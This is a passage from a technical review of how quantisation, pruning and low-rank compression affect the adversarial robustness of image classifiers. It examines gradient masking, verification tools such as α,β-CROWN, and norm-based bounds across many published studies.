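Ordinary quantisation to 5 bits lowers accuracy under attack by 9 points but leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. With the penalty, quantisation does no harm and may help a little. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which adds 9.8 points at full precision, while quantisation adds at most another 2.7.

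Defensive Quantization appears much less effective against stronger attacks. Without adversarial training, a full-precision network kept 1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and a one-bit network with Defensive Quantization kept 4%. With PGD adversarial training, the figures were 44% and 50%, a more useful gain.

Lin and colleagues also attacked the networks with adversarial examples made for a separately trained VGG-16. They report that their method, Defensive Quantization, consistently improved robustness against these examples. Their CIFAR-10 results don't fully support this. Without adversarial training, adding the method lowered accuracy on transferred PGD examples at 8/255 from 64% to 50%.

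### How quantisation misleads an attack

Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show a gradient attack how to change the input. Attackers usually solve this with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding when computing the scores but ignores it when computing gradients. The resulting gradient is approximate and can point in the wrong direction.

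Quantised networks can also produce very large scores, which can make the gradient of the loss tiny. The gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to wrong answers, and with two classes and a margin of 20, that probability is about two billionths. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, but a computer may round such small values to exactly zero, which leaves the attack no signs to use.

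In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) attacked MNIST classifiers using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Their widest full-precision network kept 17% accuracy, while the binarised version kept 78%. A small learned scaling factor in the hidden layers reduced the binarised network's accuracy under attack to 16%, so its apparent robustness came largely from the scale of its signals.

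Galloway and colleagues then trained a substitute network to imitate each network's answers, and attacked the substitute. On the examples transferred from these substitutes, the full-precision network kept 73% accuracy and the unscaled binarised network only 39%, although the binarised network had done better under direct attack. They suspected two kinds of gradient masking, one from large scores and another from jagged gradients.

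They also chose some binary weights at random each time the network ran. The narrowest such network kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack, but 38% after 1,000 steps. The attacker faces a slightly different network at every step, which slows the search for adversarial examples without necessarily removing them.

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) fixed the vanishing gradients by multiplying all the scores by a constant before computing the loss. This changes no prediction, but for a margin of 20, multiplying by 0.1 raises the probability of the wrong class from two billionths to 12%. They chose the constant using either the singular values of the network's gradient matrix or the curvature of the loss. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

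| Network | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Binarised weights | 26.98 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Binarised weights and activations | 8.57 | 21.45 | 0.03 |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does far better than PGD against the network with binarised weights, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. When the activations are binarised too, Square Attack does worse than PGD even though masking is still present, so comparing the two attacks doesn't reveal it. Restarting PGD 20 times didn't reveal the full extent of the masking either, since the network with binarised weights still kept 17.91% accuracy.

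After adversarial training, rescaling made little difference. Under the strongest attack that Gupta and Ajanthan tried, the full-precision network kept 47.17% accuracy and three networks with binarised weights kept between 39% and 42%. These figures give a fairer estimate of how much binarising the weights reduces robustness. Binarising doesn't always cause gradient masking. On ImageNet, binarised networks usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely against them.

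The activation function also matters. Lin and colleagues trained 2-bit networks adversarially, and one with tanh activations kept 71.03% accuracy under direct PGD but only 61.57% on transferred examples. A direct attacker knows more about the network and should lower its accuracy further, so the 71.03% must overstate its robustness. A 2-bit ReLU6 network showed no such reversal and kept 48.90% accuracy under direct attack, slightly less than the full-precision network's 50.51%.

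### Checks that can fail too

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the HYDRA pruning method in *HYDRA*. They tested quantised networks with transferred examples and Square Attack, avoiding PGD because of the discontinuous gradients. The networks were adversarially trained VGG-16s for CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy of the unpruned network, then that of a network with 99% of its weights removed.

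| Bits | Clean | Transferred examples | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82.7 / 73.1 | 60.8 / 49.4 | 64.1 / 52.4 |
| 8 | 82.5 / 72.7 | 62.1 / 51.0 | 71.7 / 61.2 |
| 6 | 81.2 / 72.5 | 61.0 / 50.6 | 75.4 / 65.4 |

Going from 12 bits to 6 hardly affects accuracy on transferred examples, but raises accuracy under Square Attack by 11 to 13 points. It seems unlikely that the networks became that much more robust. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a mistake, and coarse rounding may make small improvements undetectable. Both attacks are also weak here, whereas PGD cut the unpruned full-precision network's accuracy to 51.9%.

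Transferred examples are also hard to interpret, because their success depends on how similar the two networks are. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports that examples made for one low-bit network left a 1-bit network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a 4-bit network with 20%. From these figures alone, an engineer might conclude that 1-bit networks are the safest.

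Small binarised networks can be verified exactly. Each neuron switches on when enough of its inputs have the right values, so the network can be written as a set of logical conditions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, adapted a logic solver to these conditions. For each test image, the solver either finds a perturbation within the budget that fools the network or proves that none exists.

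A binarised CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, using a common approximation to the gradient, had 22.79% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but its true robust accuracy was only 11.13%. A second network was trained with a smoother approximation, whose steepness was adjusted during training to make the attack as strong as possible. Its accuracy under PGD was 24.69%, and its true robust accuracy was 20.08%. The better gradients made the network more robust and brought the PGD measurement closer to the true value.

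The exact results also show that binarising can lower robust accuracy. At 2/255, a small binarised network had a true robust accuracy of 26.13%, while verification proved 45.93% for an ordinary network of the same architecture. At 8/255, the figures were 18.93% and 20.27%. The training methods differed, so binarisation may not explain the whole gap.

Checking one of these binarised images took a fraction of a second, but verifying quantised networks is much harder in general. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard when the conditions on inputs and outputs are stated in terms of bits. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and probably harder.

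### Comparing bound and attack across bit widths

Masking still affects recent attack studies. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) attacked networks of 2 to 32 bits with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and other methods. At small budgets, the 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than the 32-bit ones. The study attributes this to distorted gradients and numerical instability, which would mean that much of the advantage is not real robustness. Adversarial patches, which change one small area of an image as much as the attacker likes, transferred well from the 32-bit network to the quantised ones. A norm-based bound with a small budget doesn't cover such patches.

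In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), Shen, Edalati and colleagues concluded that 8-bit networks were more robust than pruned networks or distilled ones (small networks trained to imitate large ones). But their software couldn't compute gradients through the quantised networks, so they tested these without FGSM, PGD and two other attacks that they used on the rest. This makes the comparison unfair to the pruned and distilled networks.

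*QEBVerif* (2022) comes closer to comparing a bound with measured robustness at different bit widths. It bounds how far a quantised network's output can differ from the original's within a small region of inputs, and compares this bound with the results of a robustness verifier. Networks with fewer bits had larger error bounds and were less robust, and the study suggests using the error bound to choose a bit width. However, bit width affects both quantities, as rank did in Barsbey and colleagues' test, so bit width alone might indicate robustness just as well. The bound also measures error from quantisation rather than sensitivity to attack.

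A full test would compute the replacement bound and run a strong attack on the same networks at each bit width. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies extremely quantised language models, calls the product of layer constants "significantly loose" and uses sampling to get a lower estimate instead. Sampling gradients can work when only the weights are quantised, but if the activations are quantised too, the sampled gradients can miss the jumps in the network's output, as in Goodfellow's example with rounded inputs.

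Defensive Quantization gives some idea of how well the replacement bound might predict measured robustness. With the norm penalty, accuracy under FGSM was 51.8% at 5 bits and 51.3% at 1 bit. For the same activation range and layer norms, the rounding term in the bound would be 31 times larger at 1 bit. The bound would therefore predict a large loss of robustness, but accuracy under FGSM fell by only 0.5 percentage points. FGSM is too weak to rule out that loss, and PGD at the same budget could hardly rank the networks because it leaves so little accuracy without adversarial training.

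## Do verifiers that track each neuron describe pruned networks better?

Under ℓ∞ attacks, a verifier that tracks each neuron usually gives a much tighter bound than a product of norms, and pruning often tightens the verifier's bound further. But pruning can tighten the bound without making the network more robust. In some adversarially trained networks, it raised certified accuracy from under 2% to over 40% while accuracy under attack fell.

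### Following one neuron

Suppose the margin of a small classifier is

$$-1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

At the clean input (0, 0) the margin is 3, and an ℓ∞ attacker can move each input by up to 1. The first neuron's input stays between 1 and 3, so it is always on. The second neuron's input can be anything from −2 to 2, so it may be on or off depending on the attack. Researchers call such a neuron unstable.

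The product of norms does not reflect this distinction. The ℓ∞ operator norm is 2 for the hidden layer and 4 for the output layer, so the bound allows the margin to fall by 8, to −5.

Interval propagation calculates a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. After the ReLUs, the first neuron lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. The worst combination gives a margin of −1 + 2 − 4 = −3. No input produces that combination, since the first neuron is lowest when x₁ is −1 and the second is highest when x₁ is 1.

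Linear relaxation avoids some of this error by writing the bound in terms of the inputs. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. For an input z between −2 and 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Only that line matters here, because the second neuron lowers the margin. Substituting it gives

$$\text{margin} \ge 1 + x_1 - x_2 \ge -1.$$

The bound is lowest at (−1, 1), where the second neuron's input is 0. The ReLU outputs 0 there but the line gives 1, and the output weight doubles that error.

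Branch-and-bound removes the error by splitting the problem into two cases. The margin is 3 − 2x₂ if the second neuron is on and 3 + 2x₁ if it is off. Both are at least 1, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

| Method | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|
| Product of norms | −5 |
| Interval propagation | −3 |
| Linear relaxation | −1 |
| Branch-and-bound | 1 |
| True value | 1 |

If the second neuron had a bias of −3, its input would range from −5 to −1, so it would always be off. Interval propagation and linear relaxation would then both give the exact answer of 1. The product of norms would still give −5, because it doesn't depend on the biases.

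Some unstable neurons loosen the bound more than others. For an input between l and u, the upper line is too high by at most −lu/(u − l). This maximum error is 1 for a range of −2 to 2, but only about 0.1 for a range of −0.1 to 3.9. The errors also widen the ranges in later layers, which can make more neurons unstable.

Splitting on every unstable neuron takes a lot of computation, since 20 of them could require about a million cases. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the best bound before it starts splitting. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN builds each split into the bound calculation, so that a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once. Branch-and-bound would decide every image if it had unlimited time, but with a time limit it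 leaves some undecided, and these count as uncertified.

### Pruned networks that are easier to verify

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pruned a seven-layer convolutional network in up to 16 rounds. After each round they reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrained. They compared methods that remove individual weights, including HYDRA and removal of the smallest weights, with methods that remove whole channels. They also proposed a training penalty on unstable neurons.

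They certified the networks using β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound part of α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and 2/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracies for networks trained adversarially with a one-step attack.

| Data and pruning method | Kept | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
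| FashionMNIST, dense | all | 85.2 | 81.2 | 1.5 |
| FashionMNIST, smallest weights with stability penalty | 3% of weights | 81.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |
| SVHN, dense | all | 94.8 | 89.2 | 2.0 |
| SVHN, HYDRA | 3% of weights | 91.2 | 82.7 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dense | all | 82.4 | 68.6 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, smallest weights | 3% of weights | 62.2 | 55.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, channel pruning | 35% of channels | 56.9 | 49.6 | 26.0 |

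Pruning can raise certified accuracy either by making the network more robust or by making it easier to verify. The second explanation fits these results much better, because accuracy under attack fell every time. The verification times also support this explanation. On the dense CIFAR-10 network, the verifier averaged 279 seconds per image, close to the time limit, so it left most images undecided. After channel pruning, it averaged 73 seconds.

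These figures don't prove that pruning made the CIFAR-10 network less robust. The dense network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 1.5% and 68.6%, and the channel-pruned network's between 26.0% and 49.6%. But the dense network could be less robust only if the attack missed a successful perturbation on at least 19% of images. That seems unlikely, because AutoAttack lowered published PGD figures by at most 6.4 points in the retest by Piras and colleagues.

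Li and colleagues give two reasons why pruning helps the verifier. In interval propagation, the width of a neuron's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Deleting a weight can only narrow that range, provided the other weights stay the same, though retraining can undo this by enlarging them. They also found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as pruning continued. However, a network with no unstable neurons is linear around each image and can represent less.

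### When certified training changes the picture

The results differ under certified training, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss under a particular attack. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 43.0% to 51.2% by pruning with the stability penalty, and clean accuracy rose by almost as much, from 54.1% to 62.2%. They do not report these networks' accuracy under attack.

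Without attack results, the verification time can still give a rough upper bound on the dense network's robust accuracy. The verifier averaged 6.7 seconds per image on that network, so it can have used the full 300 seconds on at most about 2% of images. Unless it stopped early without a result on others, the dense network's true robust accuracy was at most about 45%. The pruned network's was at least 51.2%, so pruning probably did make the network more robust on these images.

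The size of that gain is less certain. Li and colleagues certified only 200 images per dataset, and they compared the best of the pruned versions with a single dense network, which favours pruning. At a budget of 8/255, the gain was only 2.2 points, from 29.3% to 31.5%.

The choice of verifier can also change which pruning method looks best. Among five sets of pruned CIFAR-10 networks, the set trained with an older stability penalty had the highest certified accuracy under interval propagation, at 47.5%. Under β-CROWN, the same set ranked fourth at 48.6%, while the set trained with the newer penalty reached 51.8%. However, the five interval results differ by at most 1.5 points, or three images out of 200, so their ranking is weak evidence of which method is best.

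### Replacing neurons instead of removing them

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test of whether a network has become more robust or only easier to verify. The method replaces the ReLU in selected neurons with a line, ax + b, whose slope and intercept the network learns. It selects neurons that are often unstable but matter little for accuracy. Pruning a neuron is the special case where a and b are both zero. A grafted neuron stays in the network, so grafting doesn't compress it, but a verifier no longer has to relax or split that neuron.

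They started with adversarially trained networks and measured accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 100 restarts. They certified the first 1,000 test images with α,β-CROWN. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network and change | Unstable neurons | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unchanged | 31.3 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 0.1 |
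| MNIST, half grafted | 5.9 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, unchanged | 15.9 | 80.0 | 62.2 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, half pruned by gradient | 10.2 | 79.1 | 61.8 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, half grafted | 5.4 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, unchanged | 17.8 | 84.9 | 68.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, half pruned with HYDRA | 11.1 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, half grafted | 4.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 39.1 |

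The networks in the last two rows have almost the same accuracy under attack, but the verifier certifies 1.1% of images for one and 39.1% for the other. Nearly all of that difference must come from how easy the networks are to verify, unless PGD missed far more perturbations on the HYDRA network. The same rows also show that pruning doesn't reliably help, since HYDRA lowered the seven-layer network's accuracy under attack by 20 points without raising its certified accuracy.

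Pruning by gradient, which removes the neurons whose activations have the smallest gradients, had a milder effect on the four-layer network. Certified accuracy rose by 5.1 points and accuracy under attack fell by only 0.4.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) connects these results to Lipschitz bounds. Han and Kim graft the unstable neurons that contribute most to a bound on the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. In the version reported below, they also prune the smallest 30% of weights. They compare three versions of the four-layer CIFAR-10 network.

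| Training | Local Lipschitz bound | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1 | 63.0 | 36.7 |
| Certified | 20.82 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial, then grafting and pruning | 16.63 | 71.1 | 56.4 | 52.0 |

The Lipschitz bound ranks the three networks in the same order as certified accuracy. It matches the attack results less well, because the network with by far the highest bound also has the highest accuracy under attack. It matches the robustness gap in accuracy a little better, which is 17.1 points for the first network, 9.7 for the second and 14.7 for the third. Even a local bound that tracks each neuron can therefore match certified accuracy more closely than vulnerability to attack, though three networks are too few to confirm this.

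### How much certified accuracy survives compression

Sehwag and colleagues also tested HYDRA with certified training, using the same ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The verifier is CROWN-IBP, which combines interval propagation with linear relaxation and doesn't split neurons.

| Network | Dense | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
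|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 53.3 / 42.0 | 53.5 / 42.9 | 49.5 / 40.0 | 34.6 / 29.5 |
| Large CNN | 58.0 / 45.5 | 59.1 / 47.0 | 57.8 / 46.2 | 47.7 / 39.4 |

Removing 90% of the weights does not reduce certified accuracy and may raise it slightly, but removing 99% lowers the small network's certified accuracy by 12.5 points. On SVHN, the small network with 99% of its weights removed had a clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of exactly 19.6%, which is the score for labeling every image a 1, the most common digit. No attack can change the output of a network that gives every image the same label, so its robustness gap in accuracy is zero although it is useless.

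HYDRA works less well when it removes whole filters. *VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2024) trains a small network from the start instead of pruning a finished one. It begins with a random part of a large network and trains it with CROWN-IBP. The gradients also update inactive filters and neurons, which can activate them. The method periodically switches off the filters and neurons with the smallest weights to stay within a fixed number of parameters.

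VeriCompress's reported gains over the better of two competing pruning methods, HYDRA and FaShapley, average 15.1 percentage points in clean accuracy and 9.8 in certified accuracy across eight combinations of network, dataset and size. VeriCompress was worse than the dense networks on both measures in all eight cases, by an average of about 5.5 points in clean accuracy and 3.5 in certified accuracy.

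The averages are also much higher because the competing methods did very badly in some cases. For example, with 10% of the parameters of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, FaShapley had 14.2% certified accuracy and VeriCompress had 43.8%. VeriCompress's median gain across the eight cases was 10.8 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 in certified accuracy. Kaur and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the FaShapley paper because they couldn't reproduce its results with the published code. They certified their own networks by interval propagation and give no attack results for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether VeriCompress's networks are more robust or only easier to verify.

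In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) train one network to tolerate several levels of compression by adding up the clean and certified losses of the full network and pruned versions of it. They measured certified accuracy with α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When they removed 70% of the weights from a network trained without accounting for compression, certified accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about the same amount. The same pruning raised certified accuracy from 61.9% to 64.7% in a network trained with their method.

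For quantisation, they train against the worst small change to the weights. 8-bit storage cut the ordinary network's certified accuracy from 62.8% to 17.9%, but theirs only from 60.7% to 58.3%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of their method, because something other than rounding may have gone wrong with the ordinary network. Storing it in 16 bits, which normally changes very little, already lowered its clean accuracy by 12 points.

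### Limits of size and time

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes verifying large networks as still an open problem despite years of effort. α,β-CROWN won the July 2026 competition. The rules allowed at most six hours for each set of test problems, or an average of 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100.

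*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of unstable neurons matters more. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tried to verify a 17-million-parameter network, but it had so many unstable neurons that the verifier ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU. After they grafted half the neurons, the verifier certified 28.3% of images, but accuracy under attack fell from 73.6% to 49.4%.

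Removing whole channels makes verification quicker as well as tighter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing roughly another 30% of the channels cut the running time of a faster, incomplete verifier by about half for networks with certified training, and by 60% to 80% for adversarially trained ones.

A certificate for a pruned network can also cover the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if every score differs by at most τ between the two networks throughout the budget, their margins differ by at most 2τ. If τ is 0.2 and the pruned network's margin is always at least 0.5, the original's is always at least 0.1. The hard part is proving that τ holds for every possible perturbation, which is a verification problem involving both networks.

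*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reports that existing methods for comparing compressed networks with their originals often don't scale, or can't handle the change in architecture that pruning causes. SimCert instead certifies that the two networks behave similarly with a stated probability, which is weaker than a guarantee against every attack.

### Where the product of norms does better

Tracking each neuron can be much worse than multiplying norms when the perturbation budget is measured in ℓ2. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on an uncompressed CIFAR-10 network with nine layers and about 65,000 neurons.

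| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (α-CROWN) | 2.5% |
| Branch-and-bound (β-CROWN) | 5.0% |
| Branch-and-bound with extra constraints (BICCOS) | 6.0% |
| Product of layer Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The standard verifiers do badly because they compute their linear bounds over a box, in which each input varies independently. An ℓ2 budget allows a ball, in which a large change to one input leaves less room to change the others. With n inputs, the corners of the smallest box around that ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the bound can be too loose by up to that factor. The product of spectral norms avoids this because it uses Euclidean length throughout.

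SDP-CROWN adjusts the linear bounds to the shape of the perturbation ball, using a semidefinite argument that adds only one parameter per layer. It took 73 seconds per image, while the other verifiers took up to 289 seconds and computing the product of layer norms took almost no time. The product can certify 47.5% of images only because this network's layers have small enough norms.

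## What happens when a network is trained to keep its norms small?

Controlling a compressed network's norms during training usually makes it more robust at about the same size. In six low-rank networks, penalizing the norms raised accuracy under a one-step attack by 2.5 to 9.9 percentage points and changed clean accuracy by less than one point. This is stronger evidence that norms contribute to vulnerability than a correlation across networks, because the researchers intervened on the weights, although each method also changes things other than the norms. Training can also bring a norm-based certificate much closer to a network's true robustness, but clean accuracy falls considerably.

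### Evening out singular values

Schotthöfer and colleagues write each weight matrix as a product $USV^{\top}$. U and V are thin matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is a small square matrix with r rows, where r is the rank. U and V add no stretching of their own, so the nonzero singular values of the whole matrix are those of S. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer of rank 50, training therefore only has to control a 50 by 50 matrix. The penalty is

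$$R(S)=\left\|S^{\top}S-\tfrac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}\,I\right\|_F,$$

which is zero when all the singular values are equal and grows as their squares spread out.

A small penalty guarantees a small condition number, through the bound

$$\kappa(S)\le \exp\!\left(\frac{R(S)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_r^2}\right).$$

For singular values of 1.1 and 1, the bound is 1.11, close to the true condition number of 1.1. For 3 and 1, it is 55, though the true condition number is only 3, so the bound is of little use until the penalty has made the singular values nearly equal.

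The penalty doesn't directly limit the norm, since a matrix whose singular values all equal 100 has a penalty of zero. But evening out the singular values lowers the largest one if the Frobenius norm stays fixed. For example, values of 3 and 1 would both become 2.24 if made equal.

The table compares low-rank networks trained with and without the penalty, at compression rates that differ by less than two points. Except in the last column, each cell gives percentage accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

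| Network and data | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Dense network, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 93.92 / 94.61 | 72.41 / 78.68 | 43.39 / 53.30 | 54.96 |
| VGG11, UCM | 93.70 / 93.57 | 67.55 / 72.96 | 28.92 / 32.85 | 39.45 |
| ViT, UCM | 96.38 / 96.41 | 82.10 / 85.67 | 62.45 / 69.94 | 89.71 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.23 / 89.49 | 59.55 / 62.08 | 28.74 / 32.77 | 34.97 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 88.13 / 87.97 | 55.83 / 63.82 | 21.59 / 30.77 | 31.76 |
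| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 95.39 / 94.66 | 61.62 / 69.29 | 30.32 / 38.05 | 32.09 |

The penalty raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons under attack. It also raised the accuracy of all six networks against Jitter, a five-step attack that adds noise to the network's outputs, by 3.7 to 12.4 points at the larger of two budgets. Schotthöfer and colleagues say their method recovers the dense network's accuracy under the one-step attack. Both VGG networks on CIFAR-10 come close to that accuracy, but the ViT on UCM remains almost 20 points behind at a budget of 0.3.

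The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, for two reasons. First, Schotthöfer and colleagues report the penalty strength that worked best for each network and attack, which favours the penalised networks. Second, they label the attack ℓ2, and it moves along the gradient rather than using only its signs, but by their definition the budget limits the largest change to any single input number. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 0.1, the perturbation's Euclidean length can range from 0.1, if the gradient is concentrated in one number, to 5.5, if it is spread evenly. A penalty that changes how the gradient is spread across the inputs therefore also changes the strength of the attack.

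The largest gain, which is also the least believable, came under the Mixup attack at a budget of 0.75, where the penalty raised the accuracy of the low-rank VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 38.98% to 81.26%. With the same penalty strength, the one-step attack cut accuracy to 32.77% at a budget of only 0.3. Any perturbation that fits within 0.3 also fits within 0.75, so true robust accuracy at 0.75 can't be higher than 32.77%, and Mixup must have missed most of the successful perturbations.

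The penalty can also make uncompressed networks more robust. With the best penalty strength, the dense VGG16 on UCM kept 68.01% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, up from 54.96% without the penalty. A strength one tenth as large lowered accuracy to 48.89%. Compression lowers this network's accuracy at that budget by about 12 points when neither version is trained with the penalty, and by about 15 when both are. The penalty therefore makes up for the loss from compression only when the compressed network is compared with a dense network trained without it.

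CondLR, a stricter method from Savostianova and colleagues, fixes the rank in advance and resets extreme singular values during training to keep them all within a set range. Schotthöfer and colleagues warn that this clamping could hurt performance if the rank is badly chosen. They quote earlier results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 version of the one-step attack, at a budget of 0.006. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

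| Method | Half the parameters removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|
| CondLR | 89.97 / 50.17 | 89.33 / 36.66 |
| LoRA (no control of singular values) | 89.97 / 38.49 | 88.10 / 29.90 |
| Pruning by singular values | 89.92 / 36.98 | 87.99 / 29.27 |

At half the parameters, CondLR matches LoRA's clean accuracy and is about 12 points more robust than LoRA, which trains the two thin factors by ordinary gradient steps. At 80% compression the advantage shrinks to 7 points. The methods differ in more than their singular values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning. In the same results, two methods that make the layers of an uncompressed network orthogonal, which gives them perfect condition numbers, kept only 45.29% and 45.74% accuracy under attack, so perfect conditioning was evidently not the best setting.

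### Penalising the norms of a pruned network

For pruned networks, *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* adds the following penalty to adversarial training:

$$\sum_l \log\left(\tau+\|W_l\|_F^2\right),$$

where τ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Feng and colleagues call this a condition number constraint, but it is really a penalty on a norm-based bound. Apart from τ, it equals twice the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and that product is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant.

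A gradient step on this penalty alone multiplies every weight in a layer by the same factor, which leaves the condition number unchanged. As Feng and colleagues point out, the penalty limits the largest singular value, but the condition number also depends on the smallest. They report that condition numbers stayed low during training, but the penalty could have caused this only indirectly, by changing how the weights respond to the loss.

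They trained a large residual network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty and attacked both versions with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

| Weights removed | PGD | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ∞) | AutoPGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55.25 / 57.63 | 54.69 / 57.01 | 50.89 / 54.91 | 49.92 / 54.09 |
| 95% | 51.37 / 56.32 | 49.76 / 55.97 | 46.88 / 53.67 | 45.61 / 53.54 |

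This is the best intervention experiment on a pruned network so far, because the networks in each pair have the same sparsity and AutoAttack is a strong test. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.2 points at 90% sparsity and by 7.9 points at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% sparsity lowered that accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and by 0.6 points with it.

Feng and colleagues give clean accuracy only for the penalised networks (89.64% and 84.90%), so some of the gain might come from better classification in general. The penalty may also work for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. If it covers convolutions followed by batch normalisation, shrinking their weights barely changes what the network computes but makes each training step larger relative to the weights.

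They also report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% to 72.76% when they pruned 90% of the weights of the same architecture, yet the table gives 57.63% at that sparsity. The two experiments seem to have used different forms of adversarial training, but 15 points is a large difference to explain that way.

### Spread, alignment and pruning thresholds

Barsbey and colleagues drew three interventions from the terms of their bound. All of them are meant for networks that stay compressible.

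The first reduces the spread β, the inequality among the dominant terms. It penalises the variance of the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer during training. Those filters can still dominate the rest, so the layer is as easy to prune as before, but none of them is much larger than the others in that group.

The second changes how much to prune from each layer. It removes as many filters as possible while keeping the remainder ε, the discarded share of a layer's total filter size, the same in every layer, instead of removing the same share of filters from each. For example, if one layer has filters of size 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and another has 3, 3, 2 and 2, an ε of 0.2 keeps one filter in the first layer and three in the second. Keeping two filters in each would remove the same number overall but discard 10% of the first layer's total and 40% of the second's.

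On an adversarially trained ResNet18, these two changes helped the network keep its clean and robust accuracy when pruned. The improvement in clean accuracy suggests that part of the benefit is simply better pruning. Barsbey and colleagues note that pruning all layers equally can create harmful bottlenecks.

The third intervention is the alignment penalty mentioned earlier. It adds up the squared cosines between each dominant output direction of one layer and each dominant input direction of the next:

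$$\left\|(U_k^{l})^{\top}V_k^{l+1}\right\|_F^2.$$

The sum is 0 if the dominant directions are all perpendicular and k if they span the same space. Rotating a layer's directions doesn't change any layer's norm, so a gain that comes from alignment alone doesn't change the product of norms. The penalty's benefit for compressible networks therefore suggests that the product omits something that matters for real attacks.

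HARP and grouped kernel pruning also fit the theory, but they lowered operator norms only as a side effect, so their results can't establish that the lower norms caused the robustness. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any of these measures can fully offset the danger of concentrating a network's weight in a few places. They suggest combining moderate pruning or rank reduction with quantisation or distillation.

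### Layers built to have norm 1

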